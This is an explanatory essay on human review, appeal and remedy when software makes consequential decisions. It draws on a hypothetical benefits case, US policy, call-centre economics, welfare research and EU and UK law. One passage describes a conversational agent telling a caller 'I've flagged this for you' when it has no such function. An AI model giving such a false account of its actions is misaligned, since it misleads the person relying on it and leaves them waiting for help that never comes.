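# Human fallback and recourse when automated systems make consequential decisions

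## What a human route out of an automated decision consists of

Organisations use software to decide, wholly or in large part, who receives a benefit, a loan, a job or a course of treatment. Such a decision is consequential when it materially affects a person's access to something important, or the terms on which they get it. It is adverse when it refuses, ends, reduces or worsens something the person has or asked for. Software gets some of these decisions wrong, and the people affected then look for somebody who can correct the mistake. Recourse is the general term for what they may find: a way to reach a person, a fresh review of the decision, an appeal and a repair of the damage. Lawyers, call-centre managers and computer scientists all write about parts of recourse, but they use the same words for different things.

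Joan Pruitt receives $640 a month from a state benefits agency. Every quarter, the agency's software compares its list of recipients with the wages that employers report. In March, a warehouse two hundred miles away reports $7,900 in wages for another Joan Pruitt with the same date of birth. A payroll clerk there mistypes one digit of that woman's Social Security number and enters the recipient's number by mistake. The software links the wages to the recipient, finds income above the limit, and stops her benefit from 1 April. It also records a debt of $1,920 for the three months that now count as overpaid. The agency's letter to her gives the reason as "income above the limit" and includes a phone number.

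The phone menu has five options: payment dates, a change of address, a change in income, repayment of a debt, and a new application. None of them lets a caller say "this is not me". Joan tries the income option and enters zero. The system checks her entry against the employer's report, finds a mismatch and plays the same prompt again. By mid-April she is behind on her rent, and her landlord has added a $50 late fee.

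### Five parts, each possible without the next

Most people would say that Joan needs to talk to a human. That covers at least five different arrangements.

A human alternative lets someone deal with a person from the start instead of the automated system. Joan may well have had one, since she applied at a counter two years ago and a clerk approved her claim. That doesn't help her in April, because the wage comparison runs on all recipients, however they applied, and the counter takes only new claims. Where no alternative exists, the automated system can shut people out before anyone has looked at their claims. In a 2022 paper on automated systems, the White House gave the example of a Colorado unemployment system that required applicants to verify their identity with a smartphone and had no human option readily available.

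The contact route is the series of steps from the automated system to a live person. It should end with a human fallback, someone who takes over when the system fails, errs or cannot handle the case. Suppose Joan gets through the phone menu, waits fifty minutes and reaches an agent. He sees the reason code and the amount of the debt, but he cannot open the employer's report and has no permission to change an eligibility result, so he types a note without reviewing her case. The White House paper describes a similar real case, in which a hospital's software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's and she could not get pain medication. Even after she tracked down the explanation, the doctors were afraid to override the system.

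In a human review, a person looks at the decision afresh. The review is meaningful only when that person has the authority, information, time and skill to change the result. A caseworker who opens Joan's file and sees $7,900 under her number upholds the stop because, although he has the authority to reverse it, he has no sign that the figure is wrong. If the agency's answer is final, Joan cannot appeal it.

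An appeal is a formal request to have the decision reconsidered. What matters most to Joan now is an appeal to a body outside the agency, so she goes to a tribunal with a letter from the warehouse confirming that it never employed her. At the end of September the tribunal finds in her favour.

Joan may win and still have no remedy. By the time of the ruling, she has gone without six benefit payments, $3,840 in all. Someone at the agency has to enter the ruling in the payment system, cancel the debt, tell the collections unit and separate the two women's records so that the next quarterly comparison does not stop her benefit again. The late fee is a harder question because the agency never charged it. An agency can also provide a remedy before anyone asks for one, for example by repaying everyone in a batch of matches it discovers was bad.

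### Oversight beforehand, and "recourse" in machine learning

An employee might look over each night's list of stopped benefits before the letters go out. This is human oversight, and an organisation may point to it as proof that a person has already considered the case. It can catch errors that show on the file, but it would miss the one in Joan's case, because the file doesn't show that she has never worked at the warehouse and nobody asks her until after the decision. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which sets rules for American federal agencies, accordingly has separate requirements for human oversight and for "timely human review and a chance to appeal".

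Computer scientists have given the word recourse a narrower meaning. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define it as the ability of a person to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model. The model stays as it is and the person does the changing. They work with linear classifiers, models that multiply each recorded fact about an applicant by a weight, add up the results and approve her if the total reaches zero. Write the facts as a list of numbers *x* and the weights as *w*, with a constant term folded in, and the model approves when *w* · *x* ≥ 0. For an applicant whom the model refuses, the method looks for a change *a* that solves this problem:

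minimise cost(*a*; *x*), subject to *w* · (*x* + *a*) ≥ 0 and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*)

Here *A*(*x*) is the set of changes open to her. She can pay down a debt but cannot become younger; she can gain a doctorate but not lose one. The cost function puts a figure on how hard each change would be. A solution is the cheapest way for her to get a yes. If there is no solution, the search has proved that this model will refuse her whatever she does within that set. For a hypothetical applicant refused credit, Ustun and colleagues print a list of such changes, and either of these two lines would be enough by itself:

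- number of credit cards: from 5 to 3
- current debt: from $3,250 to $1,000

That helps people whose records are accurate. A lender can also run the calculation over a whole population before launch to find people who would have no way to get approved. Even a simple, fully disclosed model can leave some people in that position.

The method does not help Joan. An income limit is about the simplest linear classifier possible, but her *x* includes another woman's wages, so the calculation would amount to advice to earn less at a job she does not have. A false entry about the past would be a worse problem. An applicant cannot undo a loan default, so the method would treat a stranger's default on her file as fixed and might certify that she has no recourse, even though a clerk with the right documents could settle the matter in minutes. Joan needs somebody to weigh evidence from outside the file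 and correct *x*.

### How a menu or a conversational agent handles the call

A telephone tree is an automated menu that sorts callers by fixed options. The caller responds to a prompt by pressing a key or speaking a word, which the system matches to one of the options available at that point. Each option leads either to another prompt or to an end point, which may be a recorded message, a self-service transaction such as a balance enquiry, a queue for a particular group of staff, or a disconnection. A designer has to lay out every path in advance, and will naturally start with the usual reasons people call.

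A wrong-person match is rare, so the phone menu has no option for it. The nearest option, a change in income, assumes that the wages are Joan's. If she presses nothing, the menu repeats and the system may eventually hang up. This is the telephone tree problem, in which no option fits the case and none leads to a person who can decide it. A general exit solves part of the problem, and the White House noted that companies with automated call centres often let callers dial zero for an operator. But the operator may be working from the same categories in an on-screen drop-down list.

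The successor to the menu is the language-model agent, a program that uses a large language model to converse in ordinary sentences. On the phone, software typically first turns the caller's speech into text. The model receives that text with the organisation's written instructions and often passages from its help pages. It produces either a reply or a request to use a tool, which is a function the organisation has connected, such as looking up a payment, changing an address or transferring the call. Other software runs the tool and returns the result, which the model uses to produce its next reply.

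Joan can now say "those aren't my wages, I've never worked there", and a capable model will probably restate her complaint correctly. But the model's tools are a fixed list, as the menu options were. If the agency has connected functions for reporting income and arranging repayments, but none for disputing whose income it is, Joan can't get the match corrected however long she talks. The instructions may also permit a transfer only for certain listed reasons. The agency may have left this gap by mistake or to save money by limiting contact, but the effect on the caller is the same. Unlike the old menu, the model can also generate "I've flagged this for you" when no function for flagging exists, and Joan may hang up and wait for a reply that nobody is going to send.

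The White House described chatbots and AI-driven call systems that escalate complicated requests to human staff as a success of the customer service industry. It cited a consultancy report and business press articles, which are weak evidence. The arrangement also depends on the system distinguishing complicated requests from simple ones. Joan's call is worded almost exactly like a routine income query, so a system that routes calls by similarity will tend not to pass it to a person.

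### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), published after a year of public consultation, is the fullest official statement of what people should be able to expect from automated systems. The last of its five principles is "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback". The principles apply to any automated system, however simple, that could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources or services, so they cover even a plain comparison of wage records.

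The fifth principle has two parts. The first is that people should be able to opt out of the automated system in favour of a human alternative "where appropriate", which depends on what they can reasonably expect in the context. The second is that, whether or not they opted out, they should have timely human consideration and a remedy if the system fails or makes an error, or if they want to contest its effect on them. The office set seven tests for this second part.

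| Test | What the White House expected | Applied to Joan |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionate | More staff and stronger safeguards where the system has more power over people's rights, opportunities or access | A stopped income needs more reviewers than a change of address |
| Accessible | Easy to find and use; trials with people who have trouble with the automated system, and with disabled users | Test callers include some whose problem is not on the menu |
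| Convenient | No unreasonable burden compared with the automated equivalent | The software stopped the benefit overnight; a long paper form to restart it would fail |
| Equitable | Fair outcomes compared with the automated system, and fair access for underserved communities | A caller who cannot afford fifty minutes on hold does as well as one who can |
| Timely | A result soon enough to be of use; immediate, or before the harm, where a system can cause immediate financial penalties | Review before 1 April, or very soon after |
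| Effective | The new decision takes hold throughout the system, earlier repercussions are reversed, and safeguards prevent a repeat | Payments resume, the debt goes, and the next comparison leaves her alone |
| Maintained | Support for as long as the automated system is in use | The agency cannot close the review desk and keep the software |

The accessibility test is based on the observation that people who struggle with an automated system may be the most likely to need a human alternative. The effectiveness test deals most directly with remedy. None of the seven tests requires an appeal to anyone outside the organisation, and none sets a numerical limit, so the acceptable delay depends on the system. The White House meant the tests as a starting point for technical standards in particular sectors, and someone building a phone line would still have to write most of the specification.

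Under its own disclaimer, the Blueprint is "non-binding", is not government policy, and creates no right that a person could enforce against the United States. Parts of it nevertheless bound federal agencies for a while. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces how this happened. Friedler helped write the Blueprint and so has a stake in its legacy, but the paper sets the texts side by side. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Office of Management and Budget to draw on the Blueprint. The office's memorandum of March 2024 then required agencies, where practicable, to provide human consideration and potential remedy through "a fallback and escalation system", a phrase taken from the Blueprint. Agencies also had to notify people harmed by AI-enabled decisions and maintain ways to opt out. The final text called for prominent and readily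 accessible opt-out mechanisms, according to *OMB Finalizes Long Awaited Guidance on Federal AI Use* by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group.

These rules had little time to work. Agencies had until December 2024 to comply, and the Department of Veterans Affairs, which reported 145 uses affecting safety or rights, had extensions for almost all of them. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and the budget office replaced the memorandum that April. Friedler and Selbst show that the replacement kept much of the structure, including human review and appeal, but dropped the notice to people harmed and the opt-out. Losing the notice is probably worse for someone in Joan's position, because she can hardly ask for a review of an automated decision if she does not know that software made it.

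The new memorandum might not have covered her anyway. It governs federal agencies and creates no rights for the public, and the Office of Management and Budget's definition of AI excludes any system that runs only on rules written by people, which may well describe a wage comparison. The White House followed in March 2026 with a policy framework for AI legislation. *Trump's AI Policy Framework Leaves Most Vulnerable Exposed* (Saubestre, 2026), a critical commentary, lists the framework's seven areas, which do not include recourse against automated decisions: child safety, free speech, intellectual property, workforce development, energy permitting, innovation and the preemption of state AI laws.

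## Why automated systems make a person hard to reach

If no rule requires an organisation to make a person available, the organisation decides how much to spend on doing so. Joan's agency may have hidden its caseworkers on purpose, but ordinary cost and organisational pressures would have produced the same phone menu even if everyone there wanted to help her.

### The price of a conversation

An employee who answers the phone can talk to only one caller at a time and is paid even between calls, while software can talk to thousands at once at little extra cost per caller. As a hypothetical example, an automated contact might cost $0.50 and a contact with an employee $8. A gap that large would lead a manager to send callers to the software first.

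Automated systems can help callers too. In *AB 1609* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed a bill that would make large companies try to connect customers to an employee within 15 minutes. The committee accepted that chatbots answer large volumes of routine questions quickly and cheaply, at any hour, and shorten the average response time. Someone who works during the day can check a payment's due date at midnight. A caller with little English may do better with a language model than with a clerk who speaks only English, although the committee also cited a finding that only 29% of businesses had successfully deployed multilingual bots. If chatbots take routine questions out of the phone queue, people who need an employee should wait less.

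When a caller goes through the bot and then to an employee, the organisation pays for both, $8.50 in this example. A manager who makes it easy to reach an employee will therefore see costs rise, at least on paper, so even a manager who bears callers no ill will has a reason to hide the option in a third submenu. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed an earlier draft of the bill, told the committee that a duty to provide human service would place "massive costs" on businesses and that time limits would make agents rush.

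### Containment as a target

Containment is the share of contacts that end inside the automated system without reaching staff. A phone system can measure it without surveying callers, which makes it a convenient target. Gartner (2022), a research firm that advises executives, recommended that service managers "enhance customer containment" by making their chatbots easier to use. This is reasonable, since a better chatbot does contain more contacts. Gartner also suggested tracking how often customers complete their task and how often they abandon it. A manager who looks only at containment cannot distinguish customers who finished from those who gave up.

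In a hypothetical organisation with 1,000,000 contacts a year, all of which start with a bot, the bot passes 300,000 to an employee. The other 700,000 end without reaching one, 210,000 of them because the customer gave up.

| How the contact ends | Contacts | Saving compared with an $8 call |
|---|---|---|
| The bot solves the problem | 490,000 | $3,675,000 |
| The customer gives up | 210,000 | $1,575,000 |
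| An employee takes over | 300,000 | −$150,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | $5,100,000 |

The manager reports containment of 70% and a saving of $5.25 million (700,000 contacts at $7.50 each). The saving leaves out the $150,000 the organisation spent on bot conversations that went to an employee anyway. More seriously, the bot solved the problem in 49% of contacts, and $1.58 million of the reported saving comes from people who left without a solution.

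If a third of the 210,000 try again and reach an employee the second time, the organisation pays $9 for each of them, covering two bot conversations and one human one. Answering in person at the start would have cost less. Of this group, the organisation would save money only on the 140,000 who never return. The phone system counts each second call as a new contact, so the first still appears as a success.

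A person who gives up can lose far more than the agency saves. When Joan hangs up, the agency saves $7.50 and she loses $640 a month. If even one in 85 of the people who gave up had lost a single $640 payment, their total losses would about equal the agency's total saving.

Each percentage point of containment is worth $75,000 to this organisation. A team can earn that by teaching the bot to do something new or by removing the words "speak to an agent" from the opening screen. The second is quicker, and the monthly report will show the same gain either way. People who set a containment target may want better service, but a manager who sees complaints increase and keeps the target is harder to excuse.

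The way a software supplier charges can add to the incentive to keep customers from reaching a person. If the supplier bills $1 for every conversation its bot finishes, and counts a conversation as finished when the customer stops typing, it earns $210,000 from the 210,000 customers who gave up. A flat fee per conversation removes the supplier's reason to prefer customers giving up over transferring them to a person, though the buyer's reason remains. A buyer who wants to pay by result could define the result as a change to the customer's account, such as a refund paid or an address updated.

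Staff cuts can then make the arrangement hard to reverse. An organisation that keeps only enough employees for the 300,000 transfers has nobody for the 70,000 people who call again, who add 23% to the load. The queue lengthens, more people give up, and containment rises. It is much less clear how many support jobs have been lost this way. The California committee described chatbots as rapidly replacing human service jobs, but it cited a Microsoft paper on which occupations AI was most likely to automate, not a count of jobs lost. Gartner (2026) found that many customer service organisations had yet to see a financial return on their AI investments, and suggested that low use of company chatbots might be part of the reason.

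### How much the bots resolve

The whole example depends on the 210,000, which is the hardest number to get. When New York City proposed in October 2026 that businesses give customers an easy way out of automated systems, Steven Fulop, who runs the business group Partnership for New York City, asked how anyone decides whether a chatbot has really solved a problem. *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (Infobae, 2026) reported his question as an objection to the rule, but it is at least as good an objection to the savings that companies report.

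According to Under30CEO, a site for business owners, the city's announcement cited Gartner for the claim that chatbots resolve 17% of billing disputes and 58% of returns or cancellations. Gartner (2023) published both figures in June of that year, from a survey of 497 business and private customers that ran from December 2022 to February 2023. The figures are therefore nearly four years old, and Gartner's specialist described generative AI at the time as still making chatbots more advanced.

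The survey's method raises more doubts than its age. Only 8% of those surveyed, about 40 people, had used a chatbot in their latest dealings with a company. That is far too few to divide among a dozen kinds of problem, so the rates presumably come from a larger group whose size Gartner did not give. Gartner also counted problems resolved after the customer had used a chatbot at some stage, so employees may have resolved some of them. The higher figure is also uncertain, because CX Today's *Gartner*, a trade-press article on the same survey, gives 48% for returns and cancellations.

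The longer list in CX Today includes 52% for orders and purchases, 25% for complaints and 17% for billing disputes. That order makes sense, because a return follows a fixed procedure, whereas a dispute needs somebody to decide who is right. But the figure for checking the status of something is only 26%, and that should be among the easiest jobs for software. I trust the broad contrast between transactions and disputes much more than any single percentage.

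A larger Gartner survey covered self-service of every kind, including websites and phone menus. According to BizTechReports' *Gartner Survey Finds Only 14% of Customer Service Issues Are Fully Resolved*, 73% of the 5,728 customers surveyed in December 2023 used self-service at some point while seeking help with a problem, but self-service fully resolved only 14% of problems. Among problems that customers called "very simple", the share was 36%.

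Language models have improved a lot since then, but customers have hardly changed their habits. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026 and found that 7% had used a company's chatbot or digital assistant in their latest dealings with it, though about half said they would have been willing to. Only 27% would try a chatbot again after a bad experience, and 87% called access to a human agent essential where a company uses generative AI. These figures don't measure how many problems current chatbots solve, but they suggest that making human agents hard to reach is bad for business. Eric Keller, the Gartner analyst who presented the results, warned managers against building "containment traps". In a separate release, Gartner (2026) reported that people who refused to deal with AI most often said the ability to switch to a human might change their minds.

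The only resolution rates available come from the companies that sell the software. Comm100, which supplies chat systems, reports that bots resolve an average of about 46% of chats across its clients. The rate falls to 38% in online gambling, where nearly half of the chats that a bot handles go on to an employee because payouts, bonus disputes and identity checks need human authorisation. A supplier benefits from a high number and chooses its own definition of "resolved", so 46% is better read as an upper estimate. Even at that rate, more than half of chats are left unresolved. Judging by the gambling figures, the difficult ones tend to involve money, disputes and proof of identity, as Joan's case does.

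### Profit from hassle

If a customer gives up on a refund she is owed, the company saves much more than the price of a phone call. *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) models that incentive mathematically. It assumes that complaining takes time and temper, which it calls a hassle cost, and that each further step adds to it. In the model, the company divides its complaints staff into levels. A first-level agent hears every complaint but can pay out only up to a limit. A manager can pay more, but reaching one takes the customer extra effort.

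*Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management* (Dukes, 2016) models a company that looks for the complaint-handling structure that pays out least while still honouring legitimate complaints. The company saves money when customers decide that the rest of what they are owed is not worth the effort.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, the first-level agent can offer $20, a manager will pay the full loss, and customers consider the hassle of reaching the manager as bad as losing $30. A customer who lost $40 would gain only $10 by pressing on, after subtracting the hassle, so she takes the $20. A customer who lost $100 would gain $70, so he presses on. Customers press on only if they lost more than $50, the agent's limit plus the hassle. The company therefore pays $2,000 instead of $4,000 for every 100 customers who lost $40, without refusing any valid claims.

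People making false claims give up before reaching a manager for the same reason. Someone who falsely claims $100 and thinks a manager has an 80% chance of catching him can expect $20 from the manager, which isn't worth the hassle of reaching one. He settles for the first offer, or for nothing if the agent can't offer money.

Dukes and Zhu's main result is that a company can earn more with such levels of agent than without them. In *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), an account for general readers, they add that some companies may profit from creating hassle even where removing it would cost nothing. They studied more than a dozen companies in finance, technology and travel, partly by interviewing call-centre managers, and found that most had at least two levels of agent. One Indian call centre, which handled complaints for a seller of language courses, did not let its first-level agents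 give refunds. Callers who insisted on one had to ring the American headquarters during business hours.

The model also predicts that people who find each step harder will escalate less often and receive less on average. Dukes and Zhu point to studies suggesting that women, African Americans and Latinos may face more hassle. Competition should limit the practice because angry customers can leave, so in a separate commentary Dukes and Zhu expect more of it from cable companies and airlines with few rivals. Even these companies face a limit. MSI's *Customer Frustration by Design?*, a summary of the research for marketing managers, warns that deliberately frustrating customers can damage a company's reputation and eventually its profits.

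It is less clear how far real companies do this on purpose. The Star Tribune article *'Your call is important to us'* says that companies deliberately use inefficient processes in the hope that customers will give up. But Zhu told the newspaper that he and Dukes had relied on anecdotes and published reports and had not measured service across industries. Their model proves that the incentive can exist, but it cannot distinguish a company that exploits tired customers from one that capped its agents' refunds to stop fraud and then noticed that complaints cost it less, because both would have the same organisational structure.

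Dukes and Zhu's first level consists of human agents. A bot that can explain the refund policy but cannot pay a refund would add a level below them. It would cost $0.50 a conversation and would never make an exception out of sympathy.

### Burdens as a filter in public programmes

A benefits agency has a limited budget, and economists have offered a serious argument for making its services tiresome to use. *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) argues that such burdens, which economists call ordeals, can sort applicants by need. *Strategic Sorting* (Zeckhauser, 2019) defines ordeals as burdens on individuals that "yield no direct benefits to others", the most common being waiting time. Ordeals are meant to steer scarce help to the people who value it most and will therefore put up with more to get it.

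If people must queue for three hours to claim a $100 benefit, a woman who can earn $40 an hour would give up $120 by waiting, so she stays away, while a man who can earn only $10 an hour would give up $30, so he waits. The agency has found the poorer applicant without inspecting anyone's finances. His three hours are wasted, but Nichols and Zeckhauser argue that the gain from better targeting can outweigh that loss.

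The result depends on the kind of burden. If a complicated form replaces the queue and takes the woman half an hour and the man twelve hours, applying costs her $20 and him $120, so she applies and he does not. Deshpande and Li show formally that the original model gives this opposite result when the burden falls more heavily on people of lower ability, as mental effort may, so theory alone cannot predict whom a given hassle will deter.

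*Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) tested the question on American disability benefits. The Social Security Administration closed 118 local field offices from 2000 onwards. Staff there helped people apply but did not make the medical decisions, so a closure made applying harder without changing the standard for approval. The agency did not choose the offices at random, so in their main analysis Deshpande and Li compared areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later. Nothing they could observe about an area consistently predicted when its office would close, and applications in the two groups had moved in parallel before the closures.

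Applications fell by 10% in the areas that lost an office, and the number of people who eventually received benefits fell by 16%. The drop lasted for at least two years. If the closures had mainly put off people with weak claims, the second number would have been smaller than the first. Deshpande and Li state the test as a ratio, in which Δ<sub>R</sub> is the proportional change in recipients and Δ<sub>A</sub> the change in applicants. Targeting improves only if

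(1 + Δ<sub>R</sub>) / (1 + Δ<sub>A</sub>) > 1

Here the ratio is 0.84 / 0.90, or about 0.93, so an application made after a closure was roughly 7% less likely to succeed than one made before. The closures had disproportionately driven away people the agency would have approved.

Deshpande and Li also divided applicants by severity, using the outcome of each case as their guide.

| Severity | Outcome of the application | Fall in applications |
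|---|---|---|
| Low | Never approved | 4.8% |
| Medium | Refused at first, approved on appeal | 34% |
| High | Approved at first, with recovery possible or expected | 17% |
| Very high | Approved at first, with no recovery expected | 3.3% |

The largest fall was among people who would have needed an appeal to get what they were entitled to. Deshpande and Li assume that an office closure does not change how a case is classified. If closures also discouraged people from appealing, some of them would have moved from the medium group to the low one, making the gap between the two look larger than it is. The fall in the total number of people approved does not depend on this assumption.

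The closures reduced applications more among people with less education and lower incomes. Applications fell by 14% among people who had not finished high school and by 5% among college graduates. They fell by 11% among people who had earned under $5,000 a year and by 4% among those who had earned over $25,000. The closures discouraged 133 people without a high school diploma for every 10 college graduates.

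Deshpande and Li estimate that crowding at the neighbouring offices explains 54% of the fall in applications and longer drives explain 4%, with other difficulties of switching offices making up the rest. The average wait for a walk-in visitor rose by less than five minutes, but the number of applications that took over 40 days to process rose by 70%. The number of applicants also fell in areas that had always used those neighbouring offices.

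That finding gives some support to the case for automation. If congestion drives people away, software that actually takes routine work out of the queue could bring some of them back. Applications to the insurance programme for disabled workers, which people could file online, fell by 7%, half as much as applications to the programme for poor adults, which had no online form at the time. Deshpande and Li note that the insured workers were also better off, so the online form may not explain the whole difference. People with the least education benefited least from the form, since high school graduates accounted for most of the increase in online filing.

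Deshpande and Li connect the office closures with budget cuts, and most of the savings were in rent. Nobody closed the offices to screen out claimants. Weighing the savings against the losses to deserving applicants, they estimate that the social cost was 5.4 times the benefit, a net cost of $1.2 billion for all 118 closures. That estimate depends on accepting the government's own standard for who deserves support. If only the most severe cases count as deserving, the closures would be a net gain.

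Other programmes have had the opposite effect on targeting. *Ordeal Mechanisms In Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in Indonesia in which making households apply in person for a welfare programme screened out richer ones, as Nichols and Zeckhauser would predict. Deshpande and Li also cite an American experiment in which help with food-stamp applications brought in people who were healthier and qualified for smaller payments. A short trip to register may screen out less needy applicants where a long form with medical records does not.

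The ordeal argument was made about people deciding whether to apply, though, and it doesn't fit error correction well. Joan has already shown that she qualifies. The agency wants to hear from everyone whose record is wrong, because an unreported mistake stays in the system, and there is no reason to think that the most patient people have the worst errors in their records.

Scholars of public administration use a broader term, administrative burden, for what people go through to get something from the state. They usually divide it into the effort of learning what to do, the effort of doing it and the psychological strain. Joan has to discover that a wrong-person match can happen, get a letter from a warehouse where she never worked, and spend months being treated as someone who owes the state money. Behavioural economists call needless friction of this kind "sludge", and apply the word to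 companies as well. Both terms describe what the person experiences, whatever the organisation's motives.

### Menus, security checks and contractors

Some barriers would remain even if calls cost nothing to answer. One is that automated systems are built for common cases. Suppose a particular mix-up causes 300 of an organisation's 1,000,000 contacts a year. Adding a path for it to the bot would save at most 300 times $7.50, or $2,250 a year. If the path costs $20,000 to design and test, it takes nearly nine years to pay for itself, so a sensible manager leaves it out and does the same with other rare problems. With 300 such problems, 90,000 people a year have a reason for calling that the system does not recognise. A general exit to an employee would serve all of them, but it is the one option that a containment target discourages.

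Security checks can shut out people whose records are wrong. To protect callers, an organisation has to confirm their identity before it discusses their accounts, and automated systems give it new reasons to be careful. The California committee described how researchers tricked the computer maker Lenovo's customer service chatbot in a way that could have let attackers into live chats with other customers. But a check usually compares the caller's answers with the file. If the agency's system asks Joan to name her current employer, the answer on file is a warehouse she has never been to, so she fails the check by answering truthfully.

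Dividing work between organisations can also leave callers talking to someone who cannot help them. An agency may hire a contractor to answer its phones but let only its own staff make decisions, so even a well-trained contractor employee may have no power to change anything. Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, questioned whether the human representatives in New York's proposal would solve consumers' problems if they had to follow scripts or lacked authority, the National Law Review reports. A rule that guarantees callers a person to talk to could therefore lead to many conversations like the one Joan had after fifty minutes on hold.

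### Indiana's call centres

Indiana divided the work this way across its whole welfare system. In December 2006 the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to modernise how people applied for food stamps, Medicaid and cash assistance. Governor Mitch Daniels said the project would fix fraud, error and slow service. Until then, families had typically dealt with a county caseworker who knew their case. Under the new system, people applied online or by phone, sent their documents to a central processing centre, and spoke to whichever call-centre worker picked up. IBM's main subcontractor, Affiliated Computer Services, ran the call centres. State employees still formally decided who was eligible.

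The roll-out began in October 2007. Callers waited a long time, faxed documents got lost before they reached the case file, and no worker was responsible for a case from beginning to end. When a document was missing or an applicant missed a scheduled call, the usual reason for refusal was "failure to cooperate", no matter who was at fault. Call-centre workers could tell callers that a document had not arrived, but could not decide that they qualified without it.

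The political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who interviewed families and officials for her book *Automating Inequality* (2018), counted more than a million refused applications between 2006 and 2008, 54% more than in the three years before. Automation may not explain the whole increase, because the period starts well before the first county switched over and ends in a recession, when more people would have applied anyway. Eubanks's individual cases show more clearly how people lost benefits. Omega Young, who had cancer, missed an appointment to renew her Medicaid because she was in hospital. She had called to explain, but the state cut off her benefits for failure to cooperate. She died on 1 March 2009, and her appeal succeeded the next day.

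Daniels cancelled the contract in October 2009, and the state moved to a mixed system that put caseworkers back in local offices and kept some of the technology. Indiana and IBM then sued each other. A trial judge sided with IBM in 2012, but in 2016 the Indiana Supreme Court ruled that IBM had materially breached the contract.

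## Deciding which decisions need a human, and at what point

Indiana eventually put caseworkers back in its local offices. An organisation whose software works most of the time will want to use people more sparingly, since a claimant whom the software approves overnight gains nothing by waiting for a clerk. It has to settle whether a decision is consequential, how far the software determines it, and whether a person should be involved before the decision is made, before it takes effect, or afterwards if somebody asks.

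### Judging a decision by its effect

Organisations tend to sort decisions by the names their own departments use, which can mislead. A missed phone appointment may seem like a scheduling matter, but in Indiana the state refused a family's claim because of one. An organisation may class a failed identity check as "verification", but if the claim goes no further, the check has in effect refused it. Software can also harm someone without deciding anything, for example by leaving an application in a queue for three months.

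A safer way to decide which decisions need a human is to start from a single mistake and write down how it would harm the person, how long a correction would take, and what a correction could not repair. Even a change of address can be consequential. If the software records the wrong flat number, a renewal notice goes to the wrong flat and the benefit lapses a month later. This does not justify having a person check every address, but the clerk who handles the lapse needs the power to trace its cause and reverse it.

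Approvals and refusals of the same request often deserve different treatment, because few people want to contest an approval. Under a law California passed in 2024, health insurers may use software to help assess a request for treatment, but only a physician or another qualified professional may refuse it as medically unnecessary. Such a rule takes little staff time where refusals are rare, but an insurer that refuses thousands of requests a week has a strong reason to keep each professional's review as short as possible.

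### When a decision is "solely" automated

Many legal protections depend on how much of the decision the software made. The best-known test is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

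An agency can avoid Article 22 cheaply because the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Suppose a benefits agency under this law has software that proposes stopping 10,000 payments a month, 800 of them (8%) wrongly. If the software sends these stops straight to the payment system, Article 22 applies. The agency then hires a clerk at $30 an hour to confirm each stop. She spends 20 seconds on each, which takes 56 hours a month and costs about $1,700. In 20 seconds she can read a name and a reason code, and she changes ten of the 10,000. On paper, a human has now made every decision, so nobody can demand human intervention under the article. Having someone study each file for half an hour would cost $150,000 a month.

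Joint guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, revised in 2018, warn that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A Dutch court applied a similar standard to Uber after four drivers challenged the closure of their accounts, which Uber's software had flagged for suspected fraud. Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that the court found Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention in three of the four cases. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. The drivers did not have to prove that the review was not meaningful, which would have been very hard without Uber's records.

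An organisation can also avoid the rule by splitting the decision with another company. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a lender refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA explained the method only in outline and maintained that the lender took the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, only the lender would have a duty to explain the score, and it would lack the information to do so. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they don't invoke it.

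The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice set no lower limit for "strongly". A bank that refuses 98 out of 100 applicants with low scores is surely covered, but one that refuses 60 after looking at all 100 applicants' recent account statements has a fair argument that it is not.

The United Kingdom has kept the word "solely" and defined it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. Review by a clerk who has 20 seconds per file would almost certainly not count.

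The Act also reversed the default for solely automated decisions. British organisations may now make them on most lawful grounds, and the older restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. An organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. This weakens protection before a decision is made, but it also gives companies less reason to add a token human reviewer, since a company that admits its decisions are automated must offer a review on request, which a responsible company would do anyway.

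The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, says in its guidance on AI that for human involvement to be meaningful, reviewers should not routinely apply the system's recommendation. They need the authority and competence to go against it, and should weigh it with all the available data and any other relevant factors. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they assessed its output, the ICO may treat their decisions as solely automated.

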